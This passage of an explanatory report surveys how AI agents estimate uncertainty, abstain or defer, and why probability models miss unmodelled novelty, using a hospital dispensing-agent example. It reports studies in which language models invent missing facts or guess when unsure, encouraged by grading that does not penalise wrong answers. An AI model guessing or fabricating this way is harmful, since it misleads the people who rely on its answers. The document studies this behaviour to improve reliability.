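Conformal prediction returns a set of answers instead of a single one. It guarantees that the set contains the true answer with probability at least 1 − α, where the designer chooses α. The guarantee holds for any model, though a poor model will produce large, unhelpful sets.

For a 95% guarantee, the designer could take 99 labelled cases that the model did not train on. Each case's score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true answer, so cases that the model got badly wrong score high. The designer then finds the 95th smallest score. For a new input, the prediction set includes every answer whose score would be no higher than that.

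This holds because there are 100 scores including the new case's, and if the cases are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has at least a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95, and whenever it is, the set contains the true answer.

Cases are exchangeable if every ordering of them is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition, but cases that drift over time usually do not. Lin and colleagues note that the successive steps of an agent's task do not meet it either, because each step depends on what came before. If the hospital's installation differs in kind from the 99 earlier ones, the guarantee does not apply to it.

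An agent can act if the set holds one answer and abstain by asking for help if it holds several. In 2023, Ren and colleagues built robots that ask people for help on this basis. But the 95% guarantee is for all inputs together, and it doesn't apply separately to the inputs on which the agent acts. Suppose half the sets contain every possible answer, so they are always right, and the other half contain a single answer and are right 90% of the time. Overall coverage is 95%, but the agent is wrong 10% of the time when it acts.

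### Abstention by language models

Language models answer in free text, so abstention can take many forms, including "I don't know", a request for details and a correction of the question. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models, most of them released in 2024, on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some questions had no known answer, a false premise or an answer that had changed since training. Others called for a personal opinion or left out essential information, such as a dog's weight in a question about how much prednisone to give it at 5 mg per kilogram. For three of the datasets, the researchers made standard maths and science problems unanswerable by deleting everything before the final question.

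A smaller language model classified each response as an abstention or not, and its labels matched those of human annotators on 88% of a sample. Even a caveat or a partial answer could count as an abstention, whereas *AgentAbstain*, described earlier, gives an agent no credit for voicing doubts while it acts.

Models abstained on nearly all the unanswerable questions in one dataset but on almost none in another, which consisted of medical questions with missing details. Average abstention barely changed across versions of Llama, Meta's open model, from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters.

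Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, with the ordinary models they were made from. Reasoning training lowered abstention by 24% on average, even in maths and science. Raising one reasoning model's limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens of reasoning made it more accurate on answerable questions, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse.

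Kirichenko and colleagues also followed one open model through the stages of its training. Imitating good responses and learning from preferences mostly raised abstention. The last stage, which rewarded answers that a program could check, lowered it. They suggest that rewarding clear-cut correctness teaches a model to give definite answers. This seems plausible, since the model gets no reward for pointing out that a problem has no solution.

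Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, examined whether reasoning models lack the information they need to abstain. They gave five open models maths problems with missing or contradictory conditions, and told them to reply "I don't know" if a problem was unsolvable. The models did so on only 17% to 54% of the problems. Otherwise, they either invented the missing facts or repeated the same reasoning until they reached the length limit.

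Liu and colleagues then interrupted the failed attempts partway through and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the circular cases, the model abstained correctly at some point. They also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations, and by the end of the reasoning most of these could distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems with over 80% accuracy. This shows that the activations contained the information, but not that the models used it.

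Liu and colleagues also monitored models' activations and prompted a model to abstain when its activations indicated an unsolvable problem. Abstention rose from 17% to 61% for the weakest model and from 54% to 78% for the strongest, while accuracy on solvable problems fell by at most 2.5 percentage points. In these cases, better use of existing information produced much of the improvement that better uncertainty estimates might have produced.

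### Incentives to guess

The models in those two studies are now out of date. The most useful figures for current models come from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, whose AA-Omniscience test asks factual questions in fields such as business, law and health. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines a model's "hallucination rate" as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions it didn't answer correctly, including those it declined. This is roughly how often the model guesses when it doesn't know the answer.

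The figure below for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). The other figures come from the firm's October article, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*.

| Model | Developer | Share of unknown questions on which it guessed |
|---|---|---:|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (maximum effort) | OpenAI | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum effort) | Anthropic | 50% |
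| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | Google | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4% |

Leading models therefore differ widely in how often they guess, which suggests that frequent guessing is not an inevitable result of how language models work. But a high guessing rate does not show that a model is breaking Chow's rule. The test's main score adds a point for a correct answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives nothing for abstaining, so a model should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure. A calibrated model that is 80% sure of its answers to 90 questions and has no idea about another 10 should answer the 90 and abstain on the other 10. It will get about 18 wrong, so its guessing rate will be about 64%, or 18 of the 28 questions it did not get right.

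The denominator used for the error rate also matters. Claude Fable 5.2, which has the highest score on the test, answers 79% of the questions correctly and has a net score of 67. This implies that it gives wrong answers to about 12% of all the questions, which is more than half of the questions it fails to get right. A much smaller model, LFM3-1.7B, has a guessing rate of only 8%. A user who wants few errors overall may still prefer Fable, while an agent about to take an irreversible action based on one doubtful fact may need the lower guessing rate.

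Grading probably explains some of the guessing, just as it can push agents to proceed. Artificial Analysis (2025) made this argument about factual tests that don't penalize wrong answers. On such tests, Chow's c is 1 and the confidence threshold is zero, so even a perfectly calibrated model would answer every question.

Such habits can change quickly. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the guessing rate at maximum effort had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, without a loss of accuracy. Those figures come from an older version of the test, so they are not comparable with the ones in the table, and they don't show what OpenAI changed. Kirichenko and colleagues got models to abstain more often by describing the situations that call for abstention in the instructions.

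Better incentives would not remove every failure. Even a model with calibrated confidence that followed Chow's rule exactly would give some wrong answers above the threshold, and the threshold would still depend on someone's estimate of how bad a wrong answer is compared with an abstention. Lin and colleagues cite a theorem by Kalai and Vempala that a language model calibrated to its training text must make up some facts, at a rate that depends on how many facts appeared in that text only once. A model could avoid such errors by abstaining, but then it would answer fewer questions. Combining probabilities over many steps is a further problem for agents.

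### Calibrated steps and miscalibrated runs

Suppose the hospital update has 20 steps, compared with two in the earlier coin example. All 20 must work, and the agent's 95% confidence in each is calibrated. How often does the whole update succeed?

- If the steps fail independently, it succeeds 0.95<sup>20</sup> of the time, or about 36%.
- If one wrong assumption is behind every failure, all 20 steps fail together, and the update succeeds 95% of the time.
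- If every update fails at exactly one step, and each step is equally likely to be the one, it never succeeds.

A correct calculation multiplies the probabilities that each step succeeds given that all the earlier ones did. These conditional probabilities are hard to estimate for late steps because few test runs get that far without a mistake.

Lin and colleagues measured the effect in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, with a limit of 50 steps per run. A small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, completed the task in 51% of 512 runs. The researchers counted a step as correct if it did not take the agent further from its goal. Multiplying the average success rates of the steps gave a 13.9% chance of 50 correct steps in a row, but the true figure was 27.4%. The estimate was too low because errors clustered in the same runs.

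Multiplying the agent's own stated confidences can instead give a product that is too high, and in a separate test with chains of four questions it was far too high. In the one condition where errors were measurably correlated, Lin and colleagues found that overconfidence at individual steps contributed about ten times as much to the excess as the correlation did. An agent whose steps are badly calibrated should therefore probably fix that before correcting for correlation.

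They also asked the household agents at every step how likely the whole task was to succeed. The next table shows the average forecast minus the actual success rate among runs that reached those steps, so a positive number means overconfidence.

| Model | Steps 1–10 | Steps 41–50 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.5-9B | −0.12 | +0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.30 | +0.83 |

Both models became much more overconfident late in the run. Most runs that reach step 45 are going badly, but the forecasts did not reflect this. A simple formula using only the step number predicted success better than either model. Llama's forecasts ranked runs worse than chance. Given one moment from a successful run and one from a failed run, the forecast was higher for the successful run only 29% of the time.

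These are small models, and leading agents may do better. Lin and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but on question-answering tasks that took fewer than three steps on average. It was overconfident by 0.25 early on and by 0.61 later, though the later figure is based on only 13 forecasts. Its forecasts ranked the runs better than the step number did, unlike those of the household agents.

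Averaging over a whole run can hide this drift. In another test, an agent was underconfident by 0.17 at its first step and overconfident by 0.32 at its sixth. A standard correction, fitted to all the steps together, made the average error tiny but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged. An agent with this drift whose riskiest action comes last, such as updating every cabinet after a trial on one, would be relying on its forecast when it is most overconfident.

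A threshold on step confidence would not have caught the first mistakes either. In the household runs that contained an error, the first one came about a third of the way through for Qwen and a fifth for Llama. Qwen's average confidence in that step was 86%, and Llama's was 84%. In about six out of ten of these runs, the agent got back to where it had been before the mistake, but only 10% of Qwen's runs and 8% of Llama's went on to succeed. Lin and colleagues attribute the low success rate to the steps spent undoing the mistake.

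Even a calibrated probability of failure is not enough to decide when an AI should stop. The AI may be as likely to open the wrong file as to email the wrong person, but only the first mistake is easy to reverse. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend estimating the "intervention advantage", the expected utility of intervening now minus that of carrying on. This replaces Chow's fixed costs with a return to comparing the expected value of each action, which requires a model of what each action would do.

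### Deferring to a larger model

Despite these problems, uncertainty estimates can help agents. In *ReDAct*, Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026) paired a small, cheap language model with a large one. The small model proposes an action at each step. If its uncertainty exceeds a threshold, the large model chooses the action instead. The best measure of uncertainty was perplexity, which here measures how improbable the words of the proposed action were, on average, under the small model.

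They set the threshold using 100 practice runs, aiming for about five calls to the large model per run. They then tested the system on 400 household tasks in ALFWorld, with Qwen3-80B as the small model and GPT-5.2 as the large one:

| System | Success rate |
|---|---:|
| Small model alone | 68.3% |
| Small model, deferring at random | 77.0% |
| Small model, deferring when uncertain | 80.8% |
| Large model alone | 78.3% |

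Deferring on about 15% of steps was enough to match the large model. But random deferral achieved about 70% of the improvement, so most of the benefit came simply from consulting a better model. Using uncertainty to choose when to defer added 3.8 points, a modest gain given the sampling error. Still, Piatrashyn and colleagues report that uncertainty-based deferral beat random deferral in every combination of models and environments. In MiniGrid, a game of finding a key and opening a door, deferral raised the success rate from 85.5% to 95%, while GPT-5.2 alone reached 99%.

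Less encouragingly, the calls in the household tasks came mostly late in the runs, because the small model became more uncertain as a failing attempt went on. This fits the finding that first errors come early and with high confidence. An agent that defers only after its mistakes have made the situation look strange can still rescue a household chore, but it may defer too late when the task involves a drug cabinet.

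The threshold also shows why exchangeability is hard to maintain. Piatrashyn and colleagues set it using runs in which the small model made every decision. Once the large model takes over some steps, the small model faces situations that its own actions would not have produced, and its uncertainty scores shift. They found that this only slightly changed the number of calls, and suggest setting the threshold on runs with deferral switched on.

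The system always carries out the large model's choice, so it never asks a person or refuses. In the hospital, a small model that treats the update command as ordinary would not defer to the large model, and a large model working from the same manual might issue the same command.

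## Why probability estimates can miss unmodelled novelty

The dispensing model's probability of 0.95 could mislead the agent in several ways, and better estimates would help with only some of them.

The installation might have the documented fault. The model already allows for this rare case, so an agent that proceeds and encounters the fault has been unlucky. The input distribution might also have shifted since training. If one in five installations in this hospital's region has the fault, the list of states is still right but the 0.05 probability is wrong, and data from neighbouring hospitals would correct it.

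With unmodelled novelty, a relevant variable or mechanism is missing from the model altogether. No revision of the two probabilities can represent a background process that copies dose limits to the cabinets. Sometimes the missing piece is a link between familiar things. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) gives the example of French doctors in Panama who stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants out. The mosquitoes that carried yellow fever bred in the water. The doctors knew about the bowls and the fever, but not that the bowls contributed to the fever.

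### The argument and its premises

This is what Steele and Stefánsson call limited awareness. Many philosophers and economists call it unawareness, and Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, apply that term to missing acts and outcomes as well as missing states. The argument that unawareness undermines probability estimates has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A model assigns probabilities over a state space.
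2. Some possibilities that matter to the decision lie outside that state space.
3. Nothing inside the model need register their absence.
4. So low reported uncertainty does not show that acting is safe.

Acting may well be safe, but the model's 0.286 bits of uncertainty are no evidence about anything the model omits.

Fauriat (2026), in *The frame problem in quantitative practice*, illustrates the argument with a turkey that a farmer feeds every morning until the holiday. Suppose the turkey initially considers every value for its daily chance of being fed equally plausible. After n mornings with food, Bayes' rule gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of food the next morning. After 300 mornings this is 99.7%, and the turkey's forecasts have a perfect record. Its state space includes a morning without food, at 0.3%, but only as a missed meal, and leaves out the fact that the farmer keeps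 turkeys to slaughter them.

Fauriat concludes that omitted possibilities do not widen a model's error bars, and that nothing in the turkey's data could have revealed the omission. This is true of the turkey but not of every case. A model that leaves something out often fits its data badly, and the dispensing agent can see the odd table names. The third premise therefore has to include the word "need", because omissions can sometimes be detected.

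A theorem in economics gives that premise some formal support. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, impose three conditions:

- Someone unaware of an event does not know it, and does not know that they do not know it.
- Nobody can know that they are unaware of a particular event.
- Someone unaware of an event is also unaware of being unaware of it.

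Suppose the agent is unaware of the copying process. The last condition implies that it is also unaware of this unawareness. The first condition then implies that it does not know that it does not know about its unawareness. But the middle condition implies that in every state the agent does not know about its unawareness, and in standard models, agents know whatever is true in every state. The agent therefore does know that it does not know about its unawareness, which is a contradiction. Some philosophers reply that standard models can represent other notions of awareness. Still, the theorem suggests that a designer who wants an agent to represent gaps in its own awareness must add something to the usual state space.

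Probability estimates can still miss unmodelled novelty if we widen "epistemic" to cover whatever a question or test could resolve, as Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues propose in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025). In the two-state model, an engineer who knows everything can remove at most 0.286 bits of uncertainty, all about the documented fault, because the model has no state in which the engineer would mention the background process.

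### Closed worlds in reinforcement learning

Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*, find a gap of this kind in reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding good results. (The title refers to the economist Frank Knight, who separated measurable risk from unmeasurable uncertainty.) The standard framework is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent observes a state and a reward and chooses an action, and the environment moves to a new state according to fixed rules. The agent learns to maximize the expected value of

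G = R<sub>1</sub> + γR<sub>2</sub> + γ²R<sub>3</sub> + …,

where R<sub>t</sub> is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1.

Lehman and colleagues object that this framework assumes a closed world, in which the environment after deployment is the same as in training and each run is separate from the next. It also discounts distant harm almost to nothing. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a loss of 1,000 points a thousand steps away counts as a loss of about 0.04 points now.

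Researchers have relaxed these assumptions in many ways, but most require the designer to state in advance what might vary and by how much. For example, a designer can train an agent on noisy observations, or give ranges for the probabilities of moving between states. These methods prepare the agent for distorted versions of familiar situations, but do little to prepare it for a new type of actor or an undocumented process.

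In the main example from Lehman and colleagues, an agent has learned to tell edible from deadly mushrooms by cap size and thickness. It then finds an unfamiliar species whose measurements fall between those of the known ones. A neural network will interpolate and may confidently classify the new mushroom as edible, but leaving it alone is wiser. Lehman and colleagues add that an uncertainty estimate might not help, because a small difference in the input can matter a great deal, and that an agent that recognizes the novelty must still work out what to do.

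They contrast this with biological evolution, which has produced species that thrive in places their ancestors never saw, such as the zebra mussels that spread through the Great Lakes. The comparison is less useful for a single decision. In evolution, many strategies arise and the failures die out, and zebra mussels are among the successes. A hospital cannot run a thousand different agents and keep only those that do not poison patients. The criticism of the closed-world assumptions still seems correct, and it does not depend on this comparison.

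### A catch-all possibility

One reply to the argument is to add a catch-all possibility, "something not on the list", and assign it a probability. The state space is then exhaustive by construction, so the second premise is false.

In the dispensing example, let the catch-all have probability p and the payoffs of the unlisted mechanism. The other two probabilities shrink in proportion, to 0.95(1 − p) and 0.05(1 − p). The expected values become:

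- Proceed: 7.5(1 − p) − 1000p
- Ask: 6.5(1 − p) − 5p

Asking scores one point lower than proceeding when a listed state holds, and 995 points higher when the unlisted mechanism is present. If p is the probability that the unlisted mechanism is present, asking has the higher expected score when 995p > 1 − p, or p > 1/996 (about 0.001).

The choice therefore depends on whether p is above or below one in a thousand, and the agent has little evidence about that. To be 95% confident that p is below the threshold, it would need a record of about 3,000 updates without such a surprise, all exchangeable with this one. The odd table names are a reason to doubt that earlier updates would meet that condition.

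But the agent may not need an accurate figure. Asking remains the best of the four responses until p reaches about 74%, above which refusing is better, so an agent that can only place p between 1% and 50% can still tell that it should ask. The agent can also make a rough estimate from past surprises. If a log of 1,000 updates contains four hidden mechanisms that each appeared exactly once, a standard method called Good–Turing estimation puts the chance of meeting a new one in the next update at about 4 in 1,000. This again assumes that the next update resembles the earlier ones.

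The payoff is harder to defend than the probability. The figure of −1000 comes from knowing what the mechanism does, which the agent doesn't. If the loss from proceeding is L points and the other payoffs stay the same, the threshold is 1/(L − 4):

| Loss from proceeding under the catch-all | Asking beats proceeding when p exceeds |
|---:|---:|
| 100 | 1.04% |
| 1,000 | 0.10% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% |

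Most surprises in software updates are presumably mild, which favours the top row. But an agent that considers a large enough possible loss will ask before every action, however unlikely the loss is.

Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, developed a formal theory of choice when some consequences may be unknown. They add a consequence, x, that means "none of the above". If two medications can each succeed, fail or lead to x, there are nine possible states, of which four are fully describable and five involve x. The theory uses a person's choices to infer both a probability of discovering something new and a "utility of the unknown", which is low for someone who fears surprises and higher for someone who welcomes them. Expected-value reasoning can therefore include a catch-all without contradiction. But because the theory infers these numbers from a person's preferences, it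 doesn't help a designer who has to choose them for a hospital agent.

A trained model can also have a catch-all, an extra class for inputs that belong to none of the others. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network correctly put bottles and cans in that class, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups. It had learned what cups and skyscrapers look like, so the extra class worked only for new kinds of object that resembled them.

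A catch-all with the same p for every update will also make the agent ask every time or never. The agent needs some way to raise p when an installation looks strange.

### Detecting novel inputs

Novelty detectors are meant to provide this. If they worked reliably, the system would detect the gap, and the third premise would matter much less.

A density detector estimates p(x), how common inputs like x are among ordinary cases, and flags x when p(x) is low. But by Bayes' rule, the odds that x is novel are

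P(novel | x) / P(ordinary | x) = [α / (1 − α)] · p<sub>new</sub>(x) / p(x),

where α is the share of novel inputs and p<sub>new</sub> is their distribution. The detector estimates only p(x), so it lacks half of the ratio it needs.

Li and colleagues show that a more accurate density model can be worse at detecting novel inputs. Suppose ordinary inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and novel ones follow a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the ordinary inputs gives −2 and 2 the same novelty score, although almost everything at −2 is ordinary. If one picks a novel and an ordinary input at random, this model gives the novel one the higher score about 86% of the time. A model centred very far to the left describes the ordinary inputs badly, but its novelty score increases as inputs move right, so it ranks the novel input higher about 92% of the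 time.

Feature-distance detectors use a network's internal representation of the input, a list of numbers z. A common version computes the Mahalanobis distance,

(z − μ)<sup>T</sup> Σ<sup>−1</sup> (z − μ),

where μ is the average representation of ordinary inputs and Σ records how the numbers vary together. It measures how far the input is from the average, relative to the usual variation in that direction.

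These detectors can only use features that the network has learned. Li and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then tested it on photographs of dogs. The distance score ranked a dog as more unusual than an image from the training classes only 53.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The network had not learned features that separate cats from dogs because its task had never required them.

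On larger networks, keeping only the most relevant features improved the score by more than 10 percentage points on average. But Li and colleagues needed examples of the novel images to select those features, and the selection that worked best for one kind of novel image did worse on others.

A classifier's own uncertainty also often failed to identify novel inputs. Across 14 image classifiers, uncertainty thresholds that accepted 95% of ordinary images also accepted, on average, more than 60% of novel ones. Estimating epistemic uncertainty did not solve the problem, because that uncertainty shrinks as ordinary data accumulate, whether or not novel inputs exist. In a small experiment with three classes, detection of novel inputs got worse as the training set grew.

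Some of these misses may be harmless. In one test on language, the detectors accepted over 95% of items from a dataset with the same task and the same three labels as the training data. If the model answers those items correctly, there is no reason to stop it. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), a textbook, also treats detecting unfamiliar inputs and handling them as separate problems. For the dispensing agent, a harmless change to table names should not count against proceeding, however unusual the change.

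Fang, Li and Liu (2024) prove in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that no algorithm can learn to detect novel inputs in several general settings, though they note that some of the conditions behind these results may not hold in practice. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) show in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that detection can be unlearnable even when novel inputs never coincide with ordinary ones. Any finite set of examples, however large, fits infinitely many boundaries between novel and ordinary inputs.

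The problem becomes solvable if every novel input lies more than some known distance τ from every ordinary one. The learner can then accept any input within τ of a past case and reject the rest. With enough past cases, it will accept nearly all ordinary inputs and no novel ones. The problem is also solvable if ordinary inputs have a suitably smooth density and novel ones do not overlap with them. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may do well because benchmark data happen to have such properties. *AP-OOD* (2026) acknowledges a related limitation, that its detector has not been tested on most plausible kinds of novel input.

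If the hospital's copying process ran on another server and left no trace in what the agent can see, the installation would look exactly like a routine one, and no detector using those inputs could tell them apart. In the example as given, the agent can see the process and the odd names, so a detector might well flag them. A flag would justify raising p above one in a thousand, but it would not show that doses are at stake.

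### What broad pretraining leaves out

Much of this evidence comes from classifiers trained on narrow datasets. Large models learn from much of the internet, so perhaps little that matters is missing from their training data.

The best evidence for this reply comes from Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*. They fitted two detectors to the representations that unchanged pretrained vision and language models produced for ordinary inputs. One detector used the Mahalanobis distance, and the other used the local shape of the data. Across 59 pairings of models and tasks, both detectors generally improved with better representations, and the gap between them almost disappeared. With a large vision model, the second detector scored 94.3% at distinguishing two similar collections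 of small photographs. With a language model of 4 billion parameters, it took only 5.4 milliseconds per input.

This is a large improvement on the 53.7% for dogs, and it would be useful in the hospital. The vendor could define "ordinary" by its own record of past installations and use a pretrained model's representations to flag installations that differ from those. But the photographs in these tests were novel only relative to the collection that defined "ordinary", and the pretrained model had probably seen plenty of similar objects. The results therefore show that broad knowledge helps a system notice inputs outside a narrow task, but they are much weaker evidence that it can notice inputs outside its own pretraining.

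It is hard to test whether an input is new to a model. According to *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026), training on web-scale text has blurred the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Developers also seldom publish their training data, so outside researchers cannot easily check an input against it.

Other recent work is less encouraging. *Beyond Raw Similarity* (2026) finds that in models that match images with text, a strong match is good enough for classification but not for reliable novelty detection, because match scores become miscalibrated when the data shift. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) concludes that even very large models remain limited by their training data and can be confidently wrong about rare cases. Li and colleagues tested a vision model pretrained on internet-scale data and found that, on a hard task,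 no detector using its features could reach 95% of the possible score.

Lehman and colleagues accept that broad training captures a surprising range of useful behaviour, and that a model which has read about unknown unknowns may handle them better if prompted to. They doubt that more data will be enough, because people keep creating situations that no earlier dataset contains. Their examples of fragile language models date from early 2025 or before, and models have improved greatly since. But the point about new situations still applies, for example to a process that a hospital's staff wrote last month.

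A language model can leave possibilities out even though it gives some probability to every possible string of words, including an accurate description of the copying process. That probability is how likely someone would be to write the description. The agent's decision depends instead on how likely the description is to be true of this hospital.

One remedy is to instruct the model to stop and list possibilities before it acts. Pretraining makes this easy, since a model trained on text about hospital software can probably suggest several things an unexplained process might do. Each good suggestion adds a possibility to the state space.

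### Belief after a discovery

If the agent does learn about the copying process, it has to add a third state to a model whose probabilities already add up to one. Ordinary Bayesian updating only removes possibilities or shifts weight among those already listed, so it does not directly cover this case.

Karni and Vierø propose a rule they call reverse Bayesianism, under which new states take probability from the old ones in proportion. If π<sub>0</sub> is the old distribution and π<sub>1</sub> the new one, any two of the old events E and F keep their relative odds:

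π<sub>1</sub>(E) / π<sub>1</sub>(F) = π<sub>0</sub>(E) / π<sub>0</sub>(F).

The agent's odds of routine to documented fault are 19 to 1. If it gives the new mechanism a probability of 0.1, the other two probabilities become 0.855 and 0.045, which keeps their odds at 19 to 1. Proceeding then has an expected value of about −93, while asking has an expected value of about 5. However, these values depend mostly on the 0.1, which the rule does not determine.

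Keeping the old odds can also be a mistake. Suppose the documented fault occurs only where other software writes to the same tables. Discovering the copying process then makes the fault more likely, so the odds of the routine state against the fault should fall. *Dynamic Awareness* (2020) allows for such changes because a disclosure can convey information as well as a new concept. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) separates the two effects by first expanding the state space with the old odds intact, then updating on the evidence in the ordinary way. This seems the better approach for an agent that learns of a mechanism by finding it running.

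Some philosophers think even less needs to change. As Mogensen and Thorstad report, Richard Bradley argued in 2017 that unawareness calls for only trivial revisions to the Bayesian norms for what a person should believe at a given time. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson defends the orthodox theory together with its catch-alls. On this account, someone who becomes aware of a new possibility learns to draw a finer distinction within what they already believed. The agent's catch-all would split into "a process copies dose limits" and "something else".

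If de Canson is right, the second premise fails for any agent with a catch-all, and the problem is then to choose p and the payoffs sensibly. That would make the problem clearer, but the agent must decide whether to ask the engineer while it still has only a rough idea of p, before it makes the discovery. Steele and Stefánsson point out that people learn which situations tend to produce discoveries, even though each discovery is a surprise. An agent could learn this too, by recording how often an unexplained process turned out to matter once an engineer had looked at it.

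## Deep uncertainty and decision rules without one probability distribution

An agent with a catch-all must still decide how much probability to give it, and its evidence may be too weak to support any particular number. Economists have studied this problem for about a century. Some of their decision rules need only a list of states, while others need a range of probabilities instead of a single one.

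### Risk, uncertainty and ambiguity

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) used "risk" for cases where people know the distribution of outcomes across a group of similar instances, and "uncertainty" for cases too unusual to group. A champagne maker doesn't know which bottles will burst, but a nearly constant share of them do, so the loss becomes a fixed cost. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory has no group of similar cases to count. The manufacturer can form an estimate, and even a degree of confidence in it, but Knight warned against treating that confidence as an objective probability.

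Knight conceded, though, that in a single isolated case people act the same whether or not the uncertainty is measurable, because they treat their own estimate like any other probability. Milton Friedman later rejected the distinction between measurable and unmeasurable uncertainty altogether. In a passage that Mises Wire quotes, he argued that we may treat people as if they gave every conceivable event a numerical probability.

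Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) described choices that do not fit Friedman's picture. Futility Closet's *The Ellsberg Paradox* (2016) gives a version with two urns. One holds equal numbers of black and white balls, and the other holds them in unknown proportions. A correct bet on the colour of a ball pays $100. Most people prefer to bet on the known urn, whether they are betting on black or on white.

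Suppose such a person assigns probability b to drawing black from the unknown urn. The preference about black implies that b is less than one half, and the preference about white implies that 1 − b is also less than one half. Both cannot be true, so no single probability explains both choices.

Ellsberg considered this behaviour deliberate and orderly. People act as if bad outcomes were somewhat more likely than in their best estimates, though they don't expect the worst. The preference for known odds may be weaker than the example implies. *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?* found it to be only a secondary effect in an experiment with similar bets. Even if everyone chose this way, it would not follow that an AI should.

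### Levels of uncertainty

Walker, Harremoës and colleagues (2003), in *Defining Uncertainty*, replaced Knight's two categories with a scale. They wrote for analysts who use models to advise policymakers, and placed four levels below the unattainable ideal of complete knowledge:

| Level | What someone can describe | In the hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical uncertainty | The possible outcomes and their probabilities | One installation in twenty has the documented fault |
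| Scenario uncertainty | A range of possible outcomes, without probabilities | The agent can list several things the background process might do |
| Recognised ignorance | Neither the mechanisms nor the probabilities | The agent sees the process and has no idea what it does |
| Total ignorance | Nothing, not even that something is missing | The process leaves no trace that the agent can see |

Deep uncertainty covers roughly everything below the top row. Mogensen and Thorstad quote a standard definition that includes cases where people can list plausible alternatives but can't rank them by likelihood, and cases where they know only that they do not know. Unawareness seems to belong near the bottom of the scale.

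The scale grades how well someone can describe an uncertainty, while the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty concerns whether more knowledge would reduce it. Walker and colleagues keep the two separate and say that uncertainty due to natural variation can occur at any of the four levels. In one of their examples, the weights of newborn babies in Washington, D.C., vary from baby to baby in every year, but an analyst in 2003 could have described their distribution precisely for 2000 and only loosely for 2020.

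Reducible uncertainty can also occur at different levels. The hospital's engineer may know both whether this installation has the documented fault and what the background process does, so one conversation could resolve both uncertainties. But past records give a usable probability only for the fault. Calling both uncertainties epistemic would hide this difference, which matters to an agent about to calculate expected payoffs.

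Walker and colleagues recommend matching the plan to the level of uncertainty. They borrow a contrast between Captain Cook, who could chart a course around the world years in advance, and Lewis and Clark, who explored the western United States expecting forks in the road but not knowing where. Explorers like Lewis and Clark need plans that succeed in many situations or are easy to change.

Norton, Brown and Mysiak (2006), in *To what extent, and how, might uncertainty be defined?*, object that the scale mixes confidence with ignorance. Someone can be certain and wrong, so certainty and total ignorance are not opposite ends of one line. The dispensing agent, for example, faces statistical uncertainty from its own point of view, with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, but an observer who knows about the dose limits would place it at total ignorance.

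Norton and colleagues also complain that the scheme does not link its levels to methods of analysis. Krayer von Krauss, Walker and colleagues reply in *Response to "To what extent, and how, might uncertainty be defined"* (2006) that they meant it to help people notice and communicate uncertainty. They concede that its broad definitions make it hard to apply consistently. When experts used it to assess genetically modified crops, their opinions varied widely, and it was difficult to tell whether they disagreed about the crops or about what the scheme's terms meant. The scheme therefore seems more useful to a designer looking for gaps in a model than to an agent trying to decide which level of uncertainty it faces.

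### Maximin and minimax regret

If an agent has a list of states but no probabilities, it can still compare the payoffs. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, sets out the two best-known rules for doing so. Maximin looks at the worst payoff of each action and selects the action whose worst payoff is highest:

max<sub>a</sub> min<sub>s</sub> u(a, s),

where u(a, s) is the payoff of action a in state s. Minimax regret selects the action whose largest regret, or shortfall from the best action b in the same state, is smallest:

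min<sub>a</sub> max<sub>s</sub> [max<sub>b</sub> u(b, s) − u(a, s)].

In the hospital table, the best payoffs are 10 in the routine state, 0 with the documented fault and −2 under the unlisted mechanism. Subtracting each payoff from the best one in its column gives the regrets:

| Response | Worst payoff | Regret if routine | Regret if documented fault | Regret if unlisted mechanism | Largest regret |
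|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Proceed | −1000 | 0 | 40 | 998 | 998 |
| Staged trial | −30 | 4 | 0 | 28 | 28 |
| Ask | −5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
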